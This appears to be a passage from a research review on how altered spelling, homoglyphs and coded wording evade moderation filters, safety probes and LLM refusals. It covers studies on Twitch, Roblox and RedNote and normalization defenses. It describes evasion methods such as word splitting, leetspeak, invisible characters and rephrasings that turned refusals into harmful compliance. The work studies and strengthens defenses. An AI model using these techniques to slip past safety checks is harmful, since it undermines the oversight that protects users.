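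Seven of the collections contained both harmless and malicious messages, so they could be used to measure detection at a fixed false positive rate. On these, the last-token probe caught an average of only 38.9% of malicious messages without typos, and reading it after the added text raised this to 47.2%. Typos lowered detection by 3.5 points without the added text and by 4.5 points with it. The added text still improved detection overall, but it no longer reduced the loss from typos. Detection was already low, which limited how far typos could lower it. For a probe in real use, unfamiliar kinds of message may be a bigger problem than typos.

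The tests of probes used only Llama, though activations shifted in a similar way in the other two models.

### Changes in refusals

A typo can mislead a probe without changing the model's behavior. When Llama received "What is the capital of Crance?", the activation at the end of the message rotated by 44 degrees, but the model replied that the user probably meant France and gave the right answer.

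To test this more widely, David and colleagues gave each of the three models 50 harmless and 50 malicious prompts in three versions: normal spelling, a few errors near the end, and a wrong letter in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the answer to each altered prompt with the answer to the original. It judged that the model had understood the altered prompt as the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs, but had given substantively the same answer in only 76.6%.

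In 27 of the 294 malicious pairs (9.2%), the response changed between refusal and compliance. Twelve changed toward refusal and 15 toward compliance, so altered spelling produced a net increase of only three harmful answers. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 70% of the time. The result shows that refusals became less stable, but not that the models became less safe overall.

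The changes toward compliance occurred mostly with heavy noise. David and colleagues report heavy-noise rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. With 49 malicious requests per model, these rates amount to about 22 changes. The whole experiment had only 15 changes toward compliance, so the rates probably include changes in both directions. If so, about four-fifths of all the changes came from heavy noise, and only about five came from the lighter errors.

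The heavy-noise results offer some support for the second explanation. According to the judge, Llama understood 48 of the 49 malicious requests but gave substantively the same answer to the altered and original versions of only 31. In one case it refused the original request outright, while its answer to the altered version began as a refusal but then gave general information. A model that couldn't read the request would have had trouble producing that answer. But most of the 18 differences don't involve refusals, since the judge also counted changes in content and depth.

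The count of 294 may also make compliance look rarer than it is. A model can switch to compliance only on requests it refused in normal spelling, and small open models already answer some malicious requests in normal spelling. The share of original refusals that became compliance would be more informative.

### How far to trust the judge

Small errors by the judge could change these results. If it misjudged 5% of the malicious pairs, that would be about 15 pairs, as many as changed toward compliance. David and colleagues don't report comparing its decisions with human judgments. The judge also had to interpret the misspelled prompts. The judge's successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did poorly on heavily altered characters in Wang and colleagues' test, although English typos are probably much easier for it.

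Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to judge six pairs, all based on the same prompt about biosecurity, and the researchers left them out. Six pairs out of 600 barely affect the average. In a larger study, though, a judge that refuses the most dangerous material would remove the cases in which a failed refusal does the most harm.

### Refusals under rephrasing, and the largest models

Refusals can also be unstable when the spelling is correct. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took 131 harmful requests that GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 had refused and rephrased each one 25 times, for example by giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical. Heverin then classified 3,274 answers by hand, with a separate category for partial compliance.

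| Model | Answers that were refusals | Requests with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 31.8% |

GPT-4o's failures were concentrated in certain requests, and the kind of material requested mattered more than the wording. If failures had been spread evenly, about two-thirds of requests would have failed at least once in 25 attempts (1 − 0.956²⁵), much more than the actual share. Some rephrasings asked for less detail or only a general description, so a few of the "failures" may have been reasonable answers to milder requests.

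These figures can't be compared directly with David and colleagues' 15 changes toward compliance, about 5% of their malicious pairs, because the models, requests and scoring all differed. But the comparison suggests that experiments on spelling need harmless rewordings of the same requests as a control. Without them, researchers can't tell how much of the instability comes from spelling and how much any change to the prompt would cause.

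Similar refusal counts for the largest current models are hard to find. The results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that typos still make frontier models perform worse, but those results can't be converted into a rate of failed refusals.

In Heverin's results, the GPT-4o requests that failed at least once did so on only about 16% of their rephrasings (4.4 ÷ 27.7). A test with one rephrasing per request would have missed about five out of six of them. If altered spelling follows a similar pattern, researchers will need to try each request in many spellings before they can call its refusal stable.

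## Evidence from live platforms and real users

In most of the tests described so far, a researcher or a program decided which words to alter, how much to alter them, and whether to try again if the filter blocked a message. Real users who expect a filter make these decisions themselves. They usually change only the few words they think will trigger the filter, and they have to keep the message understandable to their readers.

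*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven large language models on 700 examples of English misinformation about COVID-19, altered in seven ways and at five levels of strength. As the alterations got stronger, the models detected the misinformation less often, but they also understood the altered words less well. The experiment used language models in place of human readers, so it can't show at what level people would stop understanding.

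### Collecting what people wrote

Programs that imitate misspelling often produce text that nobody would write. *Perturbations in the Wild* gives "gabrage" for "garbage" and "dub" for "dumb" as examples. The second change replaces one word with another. People can often tell that a program made changes like these, so the researchers instead collected alterations that people had written online.

*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2025) is a test for moderation software built from toxic words with human-written alterations. People checked the examples, and the first version (2023) kept 1,339 sentences. Each altered sentence is paired with a clean version, which allows a controlled comparison using real spellings. The alterations misled the language models BERT and RoBERTa, as well as Perspective, the best of the four classifiers in HateCheck. Ye and colleagues also found that these human-written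 alterations differ in character from algorithm-generated ones.

### Respelled comments on RedNote

One such difference is in Chinese sound-alikes. The program Xiao and colleagues used to alter the sentences in ToxiCloakCN looked for characters with the same pronunciation, ignoring tone. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, point out that real users more often choose characters that sound only roughly alike. For example, a writer may swap "z" for "zh", or "n" for "l", which some dialects don't distinguish. A lookup table of exact matches would miss these swaps.

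The researchers collected 500 public comments from RedNote, a large Chinese social media platform, and called the collection PCR-ToxiCN. They left out comments that might be unclear without their context. Three native speakers independently labeled each comment as offensive or not, with an agreement score of 0.815, and two project leaders reviewed the labels. The table illustrates the four kinds of replacement with harmless comments from the collection. Its last column gives the F1 score of one language model, Qwen2.5-72B.

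| Replacement | Example | Comments | Offensive | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other Chinese characters | 理解 ("understand") → 李姐 ("Miss Li") | 352 | 169 | 0.574 |
| Latin letters | 爱 ("love") → eye | 87 | 50 | 0.891 |
| Digits | 拜拜 ("bye-bye") → 88 | 32 | 13 | 0.741 |
| A mixture | 一个机会 ("a chance") → 1个鸡会 | 29 | 18 | 0.875 |

Replacing characters with other Chinese characters caused the most trouble, perhaps because the result looks like ordinary text, while Latin letters or digits in a Chinese sentence look unusual. The last two rows are based on very few comments, so the order of the three easier kinds is uncertain.

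The next table gives both error rates for all seven models, calculated from each model's error counts and recall (the share of offensive comments it caught).

| Model | Offensive comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.2% | 15.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.8% | 13.6% |
| o3-mini | 45.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 52.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 2.4% |
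| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 8.4% |

Guo and colleagues emphasize that the best F1 score, from o3-mini, was only 0.672. Labeling every comment offensive would score 0.667 on this balanced collection, so the F1 score does not show the models' main strength, which is that they rarely flagged harmless respellings. Their weakness was missing insults, even though the prompt said the text might contain sound-alikes.

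All five models that were asked to reason step by step before answering missed more offensive comments. GPT-4o's misses rose from 141 to 157 out of 250. One comment literally says that a building is sheltered from the wind, but it sounds like an insult when read aloud. GPT-4o called it an ordinary description with no sound-alikes. Because its reasoning started from the written words, more reasoning only reinforced the wrong meaning. Adding the pronunciation in Latin letters helped a little. GPT-4o's misses fell to 125, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 9.

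PCR-ToxiCN doesn't include normally spelled versions of its insults, so these results can't show how many the models would have missed anyway. In Yang and colleagues' controlled test, same-sounding characters cut GPT-4o's detection rate to 49.0%, close to its 43.6% on RedNote. The two tests used different sentences and prompts, but the similar rates suggest that altered spelling caused many of the misses on RedNote too.

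The collection also can't represent everything RedNote's users wrote. It omits comments the platform had already removed and disguises good enough that the researchers didn't notice them.

### A sandbox on Twitch

Researchers can test any language model on a collection of comments, but this doesn't show how a platform's own filter behaves. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, which screens live chat on the streaming platform Twitch. The team created streams that only its members could see, to keep its hateful test messages from the public. One program posted messages to the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back and the reason it gave.

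Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers sent about 300,000 messages, drawn mainly from four existing collections of hateful and acceptable text. AutoMod was on its strictest setting except where noted.

| Collection | Contents | Hateful messages caught | Acceptable messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real online comments | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages designed to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
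| ToxiGen | Artificial examples of implied hate | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real examples of implied hate | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and acceptable messages at the same rate, so a flag gave no indication of whether a message was hateful. Seven open language models did better in a comparison with AutoMod, catching between 72% and 86% of hateful messages when given Twitch's guidelines and no examples. However, a live chat filter has to work quickly, and the largest of those models would cost far more to run.

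Shukla and colleagues suspected that AutoMod relied on slurs to detect hate. They took 110 hateful messages that it had missed, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod then caught all 110. A test on acceptable text also suggested that AutoMod reacts to particular words. The researchers chose 20 sensitive expressions that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o use them in educational or supportive statements. AutoMod flagged 98.5% of the statements at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a more moderate one, although Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context.

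A filter that depends on particular words should be easy to evade by respelling them. The team had GPT-4o alter 50 offensive expressions in six ways, such as changing letters or adding punctuation. AutoMod caught all 50 in normal spelling but only 4% with some kinds of alteration. It did much better on a few very common slurs, catching all but one kind of alteration. This fits the earlier suggestion that popular respellings are easier to catch than new ones because developers have had more chances to collect the popular ones.

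The test of altered spelling was small and used machine-made alterations. Because AutoMod had caught every expression before it was altered, the score could only fall. Still, the test is the most direct evidence here that a filter in daily use can miss respelled words that it recognizes in normal spelling.

Spelling explains few of AutoMod's failures in the main test, though. The researchers had a language model look for swear words in the hateful messages that AutoMod missed, and it found none in 89.8%. Most of these messages were hateful because of what they implied.

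AutoMod also checked each message separately. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent in a row, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones.

### Two million messages on Roblox

If a filter ignores context and checks one message at a time, users can evade it by splitting a word across messages, such as "ban" and then "ana". *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* found this to be the most common technique among the users it studied closely. Roblox replaces blocked text with a row of # signs instead of deleting the message, so other players and researchers can see when the filter has acted.

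The researchers recorded the public chat in four popular games in 2024 and 2025 and used software to turn 336 hours of video into text. When they checked the software against two hours of chat that they had transcribed by hand, it had recovered 92% of the messages. The full collection contains 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked all or part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%.

A small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages. The researchers conclude that these persistent users are responsible for most of the harmful content, and recommend that Roblox check them with slower, more capable software. The evidence that they are responsible for most of the harm is indirect, because nobody outside the company can read the text behind the # signs or tell whether the filter was right. The recording also moved to a new server every hour, so some users may have had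 far more chances than others to appear in it. A user who keeps rewording the same blocked message can also be counted several times.

To study how users respond to the filter, the team chose 94 people from among those with at least seven masked messages and read 12,612 of their messages, stopping when no new techniques turned up. Besides splitting text between messages, they describe five others:

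- rewording a sentence or writing a number in words
- altering the spelling of a word
- using a code word or abbreviation
- using leetspeak
- trying one variant after another to learn what the filter allows

Users often combined these methods. After a mask appeared, a typical user tried again within the next few messages. Each new mask of # signs showed both users and researchers which version had failed.

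These 94 people were deliberately chosen to be unusual, so their messages can't be used to estimate how common respelling is among Roblox's players. We also can't assume that every odd spelling in the transcript is deliberate, because many players are children still learning to write, and the transcription software often misread # signs as the letter H or the digit 4. A "4" that looks like leetspeak could therefore be a misread # from a mask.

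The researchers also used the language model gpt-oss-120b to search for harmful messages that remained visible, checking them in blocks of 50. On 2,000 blocks that people had labeled, the model found 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. If both rates held for the whole collection, the true number of unsafe blocks would be just 44% of the number flagged (0.314 ÷ 0.714). The researchers then kept only the model's highest-confidence flags and judged 322 of the 440 blocks they reviewed (73%) to be unsafe. At that rate, the true number would be at least as high as the number flagged. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on harm, but such different estimates make the total very uncertain. People did confirm, by reading the messages, that some harmful ones got through.

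### Respelling lawful speech

Many people who respell words mean no harm. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators about algospeak, the wording people use to avoid automated moderation. The creators mostly tried to anticipate how TikTok's algorithm would process their videos. They wanted to avoid moderation they considered unjustified while making sure their intended audience could still find their videos. They complained that the moderation ignored context, made mistakes, seemed random and was biased against marginalized communities.

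In an interview with the University of Illinois, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls this practice "linguistic self-censorship". Calhoun and a coauthor, Alexia Fawcett, found that TikTok sometimes deletes posts about suicide, race, gender or sex, or shows them to fewer people. Calhoun argues that this most harms people who already face discrimination. Someone who writes about surviving a suicide attempt may have to use some of the same words as someone who encourages suicide, and a filter that reacts to single words will treat both posts alike. AutoMod's response to supportive statements shows that this concern can be justified on Twitch.

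A respelled word shows that its writer expected a filter, not that one exists. Suppose a creator writes "b4nana" because of a rumor that TikTok hides videos about bananas. If the video does better than an earlier one that used "banana", a filter may seem to be the reason, although the earlier video may just have been dull. To find out, the creator would have to post many similar videos with each spelling and compare their audiences. Few people do this, so a habit of respelling can spread and survive even if the filter never existed. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) studies algospeak in terms of what users believe about the algorithm.

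Some respelling has nothing to do with filters. Guo and colleagues attribute the respellings in the harmless half of PCR-ToxiCN mostly to wordplay and typing errors. They chose equal numbers of harmless and offensive comments, so the collection can't show what share of respelled comments on RedNote are harmless. As the example of a million altered messages showed, the number of false alarms depends heavily on that share.

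### After Instagram restricted tags

Users and platforms also respond to each other over years. In 2012, after press reports about online communities that promoted eating disorders, Instagram blocked searches for several of their hashtags and put warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from these communities from 2011 to 2014. Users had switched to variant spellings of the restricted tags, and the variants grew more complex over time.

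A hashtag search looks for an exact string, so someone who searches for "#banana" won't find posts tagged "#bananaa". A variant is useful only if others in the community know it, which limits how quickly spellings can change and gives moderators time to learn them. Roblox players can change spellings more freely, because a new spelling needs to make sense only to the people in the chat at that moment.

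Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reported that posts under the variant tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts in the wider community. This comparison alone can't establish the title's further claim that banning words makes things worse. The people who cared enough to learn the new tags may have been the most unwell to begin with, in which case the ban would have separated them from the others without changing what they wrote. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) gives a reason for caution about relaxing moderation. It compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok, and linked weaker moderation to closed groups that amplified support for anorexia. That comparison is also observational, and the three platforms differ in more than their moderation.

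Some users have moved beyond respelling. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who avoided hashtags and other textual clues, which left text-reading software with no altered spellings to correct. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Klug describes a similar pattern on TikTok, where the platform soon recognizes a new spelling and people move on to other codes, images or gestures. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found that coded words, of 13 types, were also widespread in 1,755 potentially harmful videos that the Chinese video platforms Douyin and Kwai had recommended to teenagers. Many were everyday phrases in normal spelling.

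A defense against altered spelling may therefore work but have little effect on the amount of harmful content if users replace respellings with something else. It could also help by making messages harder for newcomers to find or understand, though none of these studies measured that benefit.

### What outsiders can't count

To calculate a live filter's false negative rate, researchers need to know how many harmful messages people tried to post. Outsiders can see some of the misses but rarely the messages the filter caught. Suppose a researcher finds 300 respelled insults on a platform that deletes whatever its filter catches. The researcher can't tell from these whether users wrote 400 such insults, of which the filter missed 75%, or 3,000, of which it missed 10%.

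Even the misses are hard to count, because they are rare. If one message in a thousand is a respelled threat that got past the filter, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about ten. A count of ten is compatible with a true rate from about half to nearly double one in a thousand. Researchers therefore search where they expect to find more examples, as the Roblox team did by choosing users with many masked messages, but the resulting sample no longer represents the platform.

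A respelled message may also stay online for reasons other than its spelling. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) followed TikTok videos that used sounds popular with the far right, and found that few disappeared even when the audio or text was openly hateful. It suggests that TikTok depends heavily on users to report such videos. In TikTok's own figures, automated detection accounts for almost all removals, but those figures cover only what the company removed, so both claims could be true. If a platform leaves openly hateful videos online, researchers can't conclude that a disguised one stayed up because of its disguise.

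Platforms also keep their filters private and change them without notice. Shukla and colleagues considered the 43 largest platforms with user-generated content and found only two, Twitch and Reddit, that let them test advanced moderation tools without exposing the public to the messages. Even on Twitch, some messages vanished before they reached AutoMod, apparently because of an earlier filter that the company doesn't document. Twitch also kept banning the team's accounts, so they had to create 30. AutoMod gave consistent decisions when they sent the same messages in a different order, but that shows only that it was stable over a short period. Perspective's scores changed during the work on *NoisyHate*. The Roblox recordings span parts of two years, so they may reflect several versions of the filter.

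Controlled tests avoid most of these problems, but they omit the writer's choices. The table compares the main studies from this section with SinoGlyphBench.

| Study | Who chose the alteration | Compared with normal spelling | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SinoGlyphBench | Researchers | Yes | Language models |
| NoisyHate | People online | Yes | Language models and Perspective |
| PCR-ToxiCN | People online | No | Language models |
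| Twitch, main test | Nobody | No | A live platform's filter |
| Twitch, spelling test | GPT-4o | Yes | A live platform's filter |
| Roblox | Players | No | A live platform's filter |

None of these studies sent both human-written respellings and their normal versions through a live platform's filter. A team could do this by running NoisyHate's sentence pairs through a sandbox like the one on Twitch. That experiment would measure how human respellings affect a live filter. It would still need harmless respellings to measure false alarms, and repeated attempts to imitate a persistent user.

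## Trials of normalization before classification

Normalization, the most direct defense against altered spelling, converts altered text to a standard form before classification, so that "b4nana" reaches the classifier as "banana". It works with any classifier and requires no retraining. But a program can't always distinguish a disguise from a character that is merely unusual, so every method also changes some text that nobody disguised.

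The table shows what simple versions of the main methods do to harmless words.

| Method | What it repairs | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalization (NFKC) | ｂａｎａｎａ → banana | "1¼ cups" → "11/4 cups" |
| Look-alike table | bаnana (with a Cyrillic "а") → banana | Russian оса ("wasp") → "oca", a root vegetable |
| Removing invisible characters | "ba" and "nana" with a hidden character between them → banana | Persian for "a letter" → "names" |
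| Joining spaced letters | b a n a n a → banana | "vitamins A B C" → "vitamins ABC" |
| Shortening repeated letters | bananaaaa → banana | "coffee" → "cofe" |
| Reversing leetspeak | b4nana → banana | "MP3" → "MPE" |
| Spelling correction | bannana → banana | the surname "Smyth" → "Smith" |
| Rewriting by a language model | bunanna → banana | potentially any word |

Other users still see the message as its writer typed it, so the damage matters only when it changes the classifier's decision.

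### Why NFKC leaves look-alikes alone

Unicode, the standard that gives each character its code point, often has several ways to write essentially the same character. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look the same. For example, "Ç" can be a single code point or a "C" followed by a cedilla. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and covers variants that may look different, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5.

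Normalization Form KC, or NFKC, removes both kinds of variation in three steps:

1. It breaks each character into its simplest equivalent parts, so the joined character "ﬁ" becomes "f" and "i".
2. It puts accents and other marks in a fixed order.
3. It recombines letters and marks into single characters where the standard provides them.

Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" look the same but belong to different alphabets. Unicode doesn't treat them as equivalent, so NFKC leaves both unchanged. It also doesn't change plain unaccented letters or digits, so it can't repair "b4nana" or "bnaana".

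The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because it can erase distinctions that affect meaning. For example, it turns "2⁵" into "25".

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested NFKC against homoglyphs on an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. When they replaced 20% of the characters in machine-written English texts, about 60 per text, with look-alikes, 41% of the texts escaped detection. Applying NFKC did not change that figure, but using a table to replace common look-alikes with Latin letters reduced it to 2%.

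The 2% figure shows that the table restored the detector's usual behavior, but at its default threshold the detector labeled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine-written. The test also covered only one detector.

### How large should a look-alike table be?

The best-known list of look-alike characters accompanies Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025). The standard deals with identifiers, such as web addresses, where one name might pass for another. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the technical blogger paultendo puts the list at about 6,565 characters and notes that it is meant to detect look-alikes, not to normalize text.

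Detecting lookalike names only requires comparing them, so the normalized text doesn't have to be a real word. A program that turns every capital "I" into a lowercase "l" will correctly match "Ice" with "lce". But a classifier that receives "lce" in place of "Ice" has lost a word it could recognize.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared this list with a much smaller one on nine AI-text detectors. They call their study two-sided because they altered human-written texts as well as machine-written ones. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, then kept it fixed. Their small table has 47 entries, nearly all Cyrillic or Greek. The full list has 1,861 entries that map to plain Latin letters and other basic characters. The next table compares the two lists on RAID and DetectRL, which are collections of English texts.

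| Collection | Table | Substitutions undone | Unaltered texts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | Small | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| RAID | Full | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| DetectRL | Small | 61.8% | 0.8% |
| DetectRL | Full | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The small table did well on RAID because it covers the characters that RAID's program substitutes. On DetectRL, which uses other substitutions, it left more than a third of the substituted characters in place. The full list worked well on both collections but changed more than five times as many unaltered RAID texts as the small table did.

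Four of the nine detectors also wrongly flagged more human texts as machine-written with the full list, while none did with the small table. The count of four includes any increase, however slight, so it doesn't show how many more writers would have their work wrongly flagged.

The full list also did not help the detectors more than the small table did. On altered RAID texts, the small table restored detection to between 86 and 104% of its normal level, and the full list to between 80 and 105%. Detection was better with the full list for three detectors, worse for four and the same for two.

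These results may not carry over to safety classifiers. Most of the nine detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, so one strange word anywhere can change the score. A safety classifier detects harmful meaning, which often depends on a few key words. Its output might not change because of "lce" in a message about drinks, but it might miss a threat if the table damages a key word. The texts given to the detectors also had at least 30 words, while many chat messages are much shorter, so one damaged word is a larger part of the evidence. The shares of substitutions undone and texts changed don't depend on the detector, so they are more transferable, but only to similar English text.

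A table that replaces every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would corrupt genuine Cyrillic text, turning the Russian "банан" ("banana") into a mixture of the two alphabets. One solution is to replace Cyrillic letters only in words that also contain Latin ones. This leaves Russian sentences intact, but it misses an English word such as "cocoa" written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

### Invisible characters

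Some Unicode characters take up no space on the screen. Inserting them between the letters of "banana" leaves the word looking the same but prevents the tokenizer from splitting it into its usual tokens.

A program can delete invisible characters from English text. When Shill and Nandi inserted such characters into texts, the altered versions shared no three-character sequences with the originals. Removing the characters and applying their other repairs restored 97% of the texts exactly. The rest differed only because NFKC normalization had also changed characters that were in the originals. One detector had flagged 98.5% of human-written texts containing invisible characters, and the repair brought this back to 1.0%.

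Other languages need some of these characters. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word means "a letter" with an invisible character and "names" without it. Removing such a character misspells the Malayalam word for "eyewitness" and makes the first part of the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka look wrong. The Consortium therefore recommends that identifier systems for these languages allow the characters, but only where the spelling requires them. A message filter could follow the same rule, although it would have to account for how each script works.

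### Spaces, repeated letters and digits

A program can fix extra spaces between words by replacing each run of spaces with a single one. In Shill and Nandi's test, adding this step restored detection to 90–100% of normal for all nine detectors but increased false positives for one. Extra spaces inside words are harder to fix because the program must decide which letters belong together.

Repeated letters pose a similar problem. Reducing every run to one letter turns "coffee" into "cofe", while allowing runs of two preserves "coffee" but only shortens "baaanana" to "baanana". When decoding leetspeak, a program can leave ordinary numbers unchanged, so that "4 bananas" doesn't become "a bananas", but this doesn't protect names such as "MP3", which mix letters and digits.

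The developers of *Baszta*, the Polish classifier that had trouble with added spaces, homoglyphs and leetspeak, wrote a program that replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, joins spaced letters, shortens runs of repeated letters and reverses leetspeak. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged. They tested it on 520 Polish prompts, altered in six ways, and measured F1 scores averaged over five categories of harm. The classifier scored 0.496 on the original prompts.

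| Alteration | Score, no repair | Score, repaired | Flip rate, no repair | Flip rate, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
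| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Alterations lowered the average score by about 9 points, and the repairs recovered 6.9 of them. The program doesn't try to restore missing accents, because it would have to guess which word was meant. For example, the Polish "łoś" ("moose") becomes "los" ("fate") without its accents.

The repairs worked least well on the heavy combination, possibly because one alteration can prevent a rule from repairing another. For example, a rule that joins only single letters would stop at the 4 in "b 4 n a n a".

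The flip rate is probably more reliable here than the average score, which gives every category equal weight even though the collection has very few examples of vulgar language. A handful of decisions can therefore shift the average score noticeably. The flip rate is based on 2,600 decisions, because the classifier makes five for each prompt, one per category. The repairs reduced the average number of flipped decisions from about 226 to 78.

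The trial has two larger weaknesses. First, the developers reversed alterations they had made themselves, and three of the six kinds had also appeared in the classifier's training. They call the test a "partly closed loop" and acknowledge that it doesn't cover a writer who adapts to the defense. A fairer trial would use alterations made by someone else, such as the Polish HateCheck tests that first exposed the weakness to altered spelling. Second, almost all the prompts are harmful, so the trial can't measure how often repairs cause false alarms on harmless messages.

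### When the developer knows the test

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, measured how much it can matter to know the kinds of attack in advance. They tested two sanitizers, programs that clean text before a model reads it. They wrote the first using only some of the planned kinds of attack, then froze its code before seeing any results on the others. They wrote the second, the informed sanitizer, using the complete list, but before any results existed.

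The sanitizers protected a model that reads a text and chooses among several options, for example to sort customer messages. Language models had labeled the 566 synthetic test items. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that the model got wrong after the researchers applied 12 Unicode tricks to the text, such as invisible characters, added accents, wide letters and Greek look-alikes. The researchers wrote the frozen sanitizer from examples that included none of these 12 tricks, but its rules still undid some of the damage.

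| Model | No sanitizer | Frozen | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version | 34.9 | 23.7 | 1.5 |
| Released version | 36.2 | 25.2 | 2.3 |

For the fine-tuned version, the frozen sanitizer prevented about a third of the losses, and the informed one prevented about 96%. If a developer reported only the 96% figure, Unicode tricks would look like a solved problem.

However, the informed sanitizer also had broader rules. It applied NFKC and removed whole classes of characters, while the frozen one removed only zero-width spaces and replaced only Cyrillic look-alikes. A careful developer might have chosen the broader rules without knowing what the test contained. The comparison therefore also supports writing rules for whole classes of characters instead of for known examples.

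The informed sanitizer's broader rules worked less well on the typing errors, look-alikes and padding that the frozen sanitizer was written for. On these, the frozen sanitizer reduced the fine-tuned model's losses from 17.5% to 12.0%, while the informed one reduced them to 15.7%. Neither measurably reduced the model's accuracy on unaltered text. The model wasn't a safety classifier, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about moderation. The gap between the two sanitizers is more useful because it shows how poorly a test on familiar alterations can predict performance on new ones.

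### Spelling correction and an early surprise

Unicode rules can't repair "bannana" or "bnaana", because every character in them is an ordinary letter. Fixing them requires a spelling corrector that checks words against a dictionary and, ideally, uses the rest of the sentence to choose the right correction.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a word-recognition neural network in front of a classifier. Its design is based on Rawlinson's findings about human readers. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so "banana" and "bnaana" look identical to it. It also uses the rest of the sentence to choose the most likely word.

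The researchers tested it on movie reviews that BERT had to label as positive or negative. For each review, a program tried allowed single-character changes until one made BERT mislabel the review. It could swap, drop or add letters, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, always inside a word of at least four letters. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. People checked 50 of the altered reviews that BERT mislabeled and judged that 48 still expressed the same opinion.

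The recognizer sometimes met a word outside its vocabulary, and the researchers tried three ways of handling this:

- **pass-through**, which leaves the word as the writer spelled it
- **background**, which asks a second recognizer trained on more text
- **neutral**, which replaces the word with "a"

The next table compares these methods with an ordinary spell checker, After the Deadline. The first column of figures gives the share of words that each corrector got wrong in text where nearly all the longer words were misspelled. The other two columns give BERT's accuracy on the reviews.

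| Corrector | Words wrong | Accuracy, no changes | Accuracy, one chosen change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% |
| Spell checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% |
| Background | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Neutral | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% |

The background version recognized words best, but the neutral version protected the classifier better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by a property they call sensitivity:

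sensitivity = number of different outputs ÷ number of possible alterations

They average this over many sentences. With BERT as the classifier, sensitivity was 30.3% for pass-through, 14.7% for background and 11.3% for neutral.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of protection because a writer who can keep trying needs only one altered spelling that works. Suppose a writer can alter a word in 100 ways. One recognizer corrects 93 of them and turns the other seven into seven different wrong words. Another corrects only 89 but turns the other 11 into "a". The first is more accurate, but it gives the writer seven different ways to mislead the classifier instead of one.

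The difference between 73% and 75% is small. Pass-through and neutral offer a clearer comparison. They got almost the same share of words wrong, but the accuracy they preserved differed by 7 points.

Replacing unknown words with "a" can remove useful information. On another task, deciding whether two sentences had the same meaning, the neutral version lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% because it also replaced correctly spelled names. It could do more harm in moderation. A movie review usually contains several clues to the writer's opinion, but an abusive message may depend on a single insult. If the insult is too new to be in the recognizer's vocabulary, the neutral version removes it before the message reaches the classifier.

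Spelling correction can also fail when the altered word is a real word. A corrector that checks one word at a time won't change "flour" to "flower", because "flour" is spelled correctly, but one that uses context may detect the mistake in "a bunch of flour".

### Rewriting by a language model

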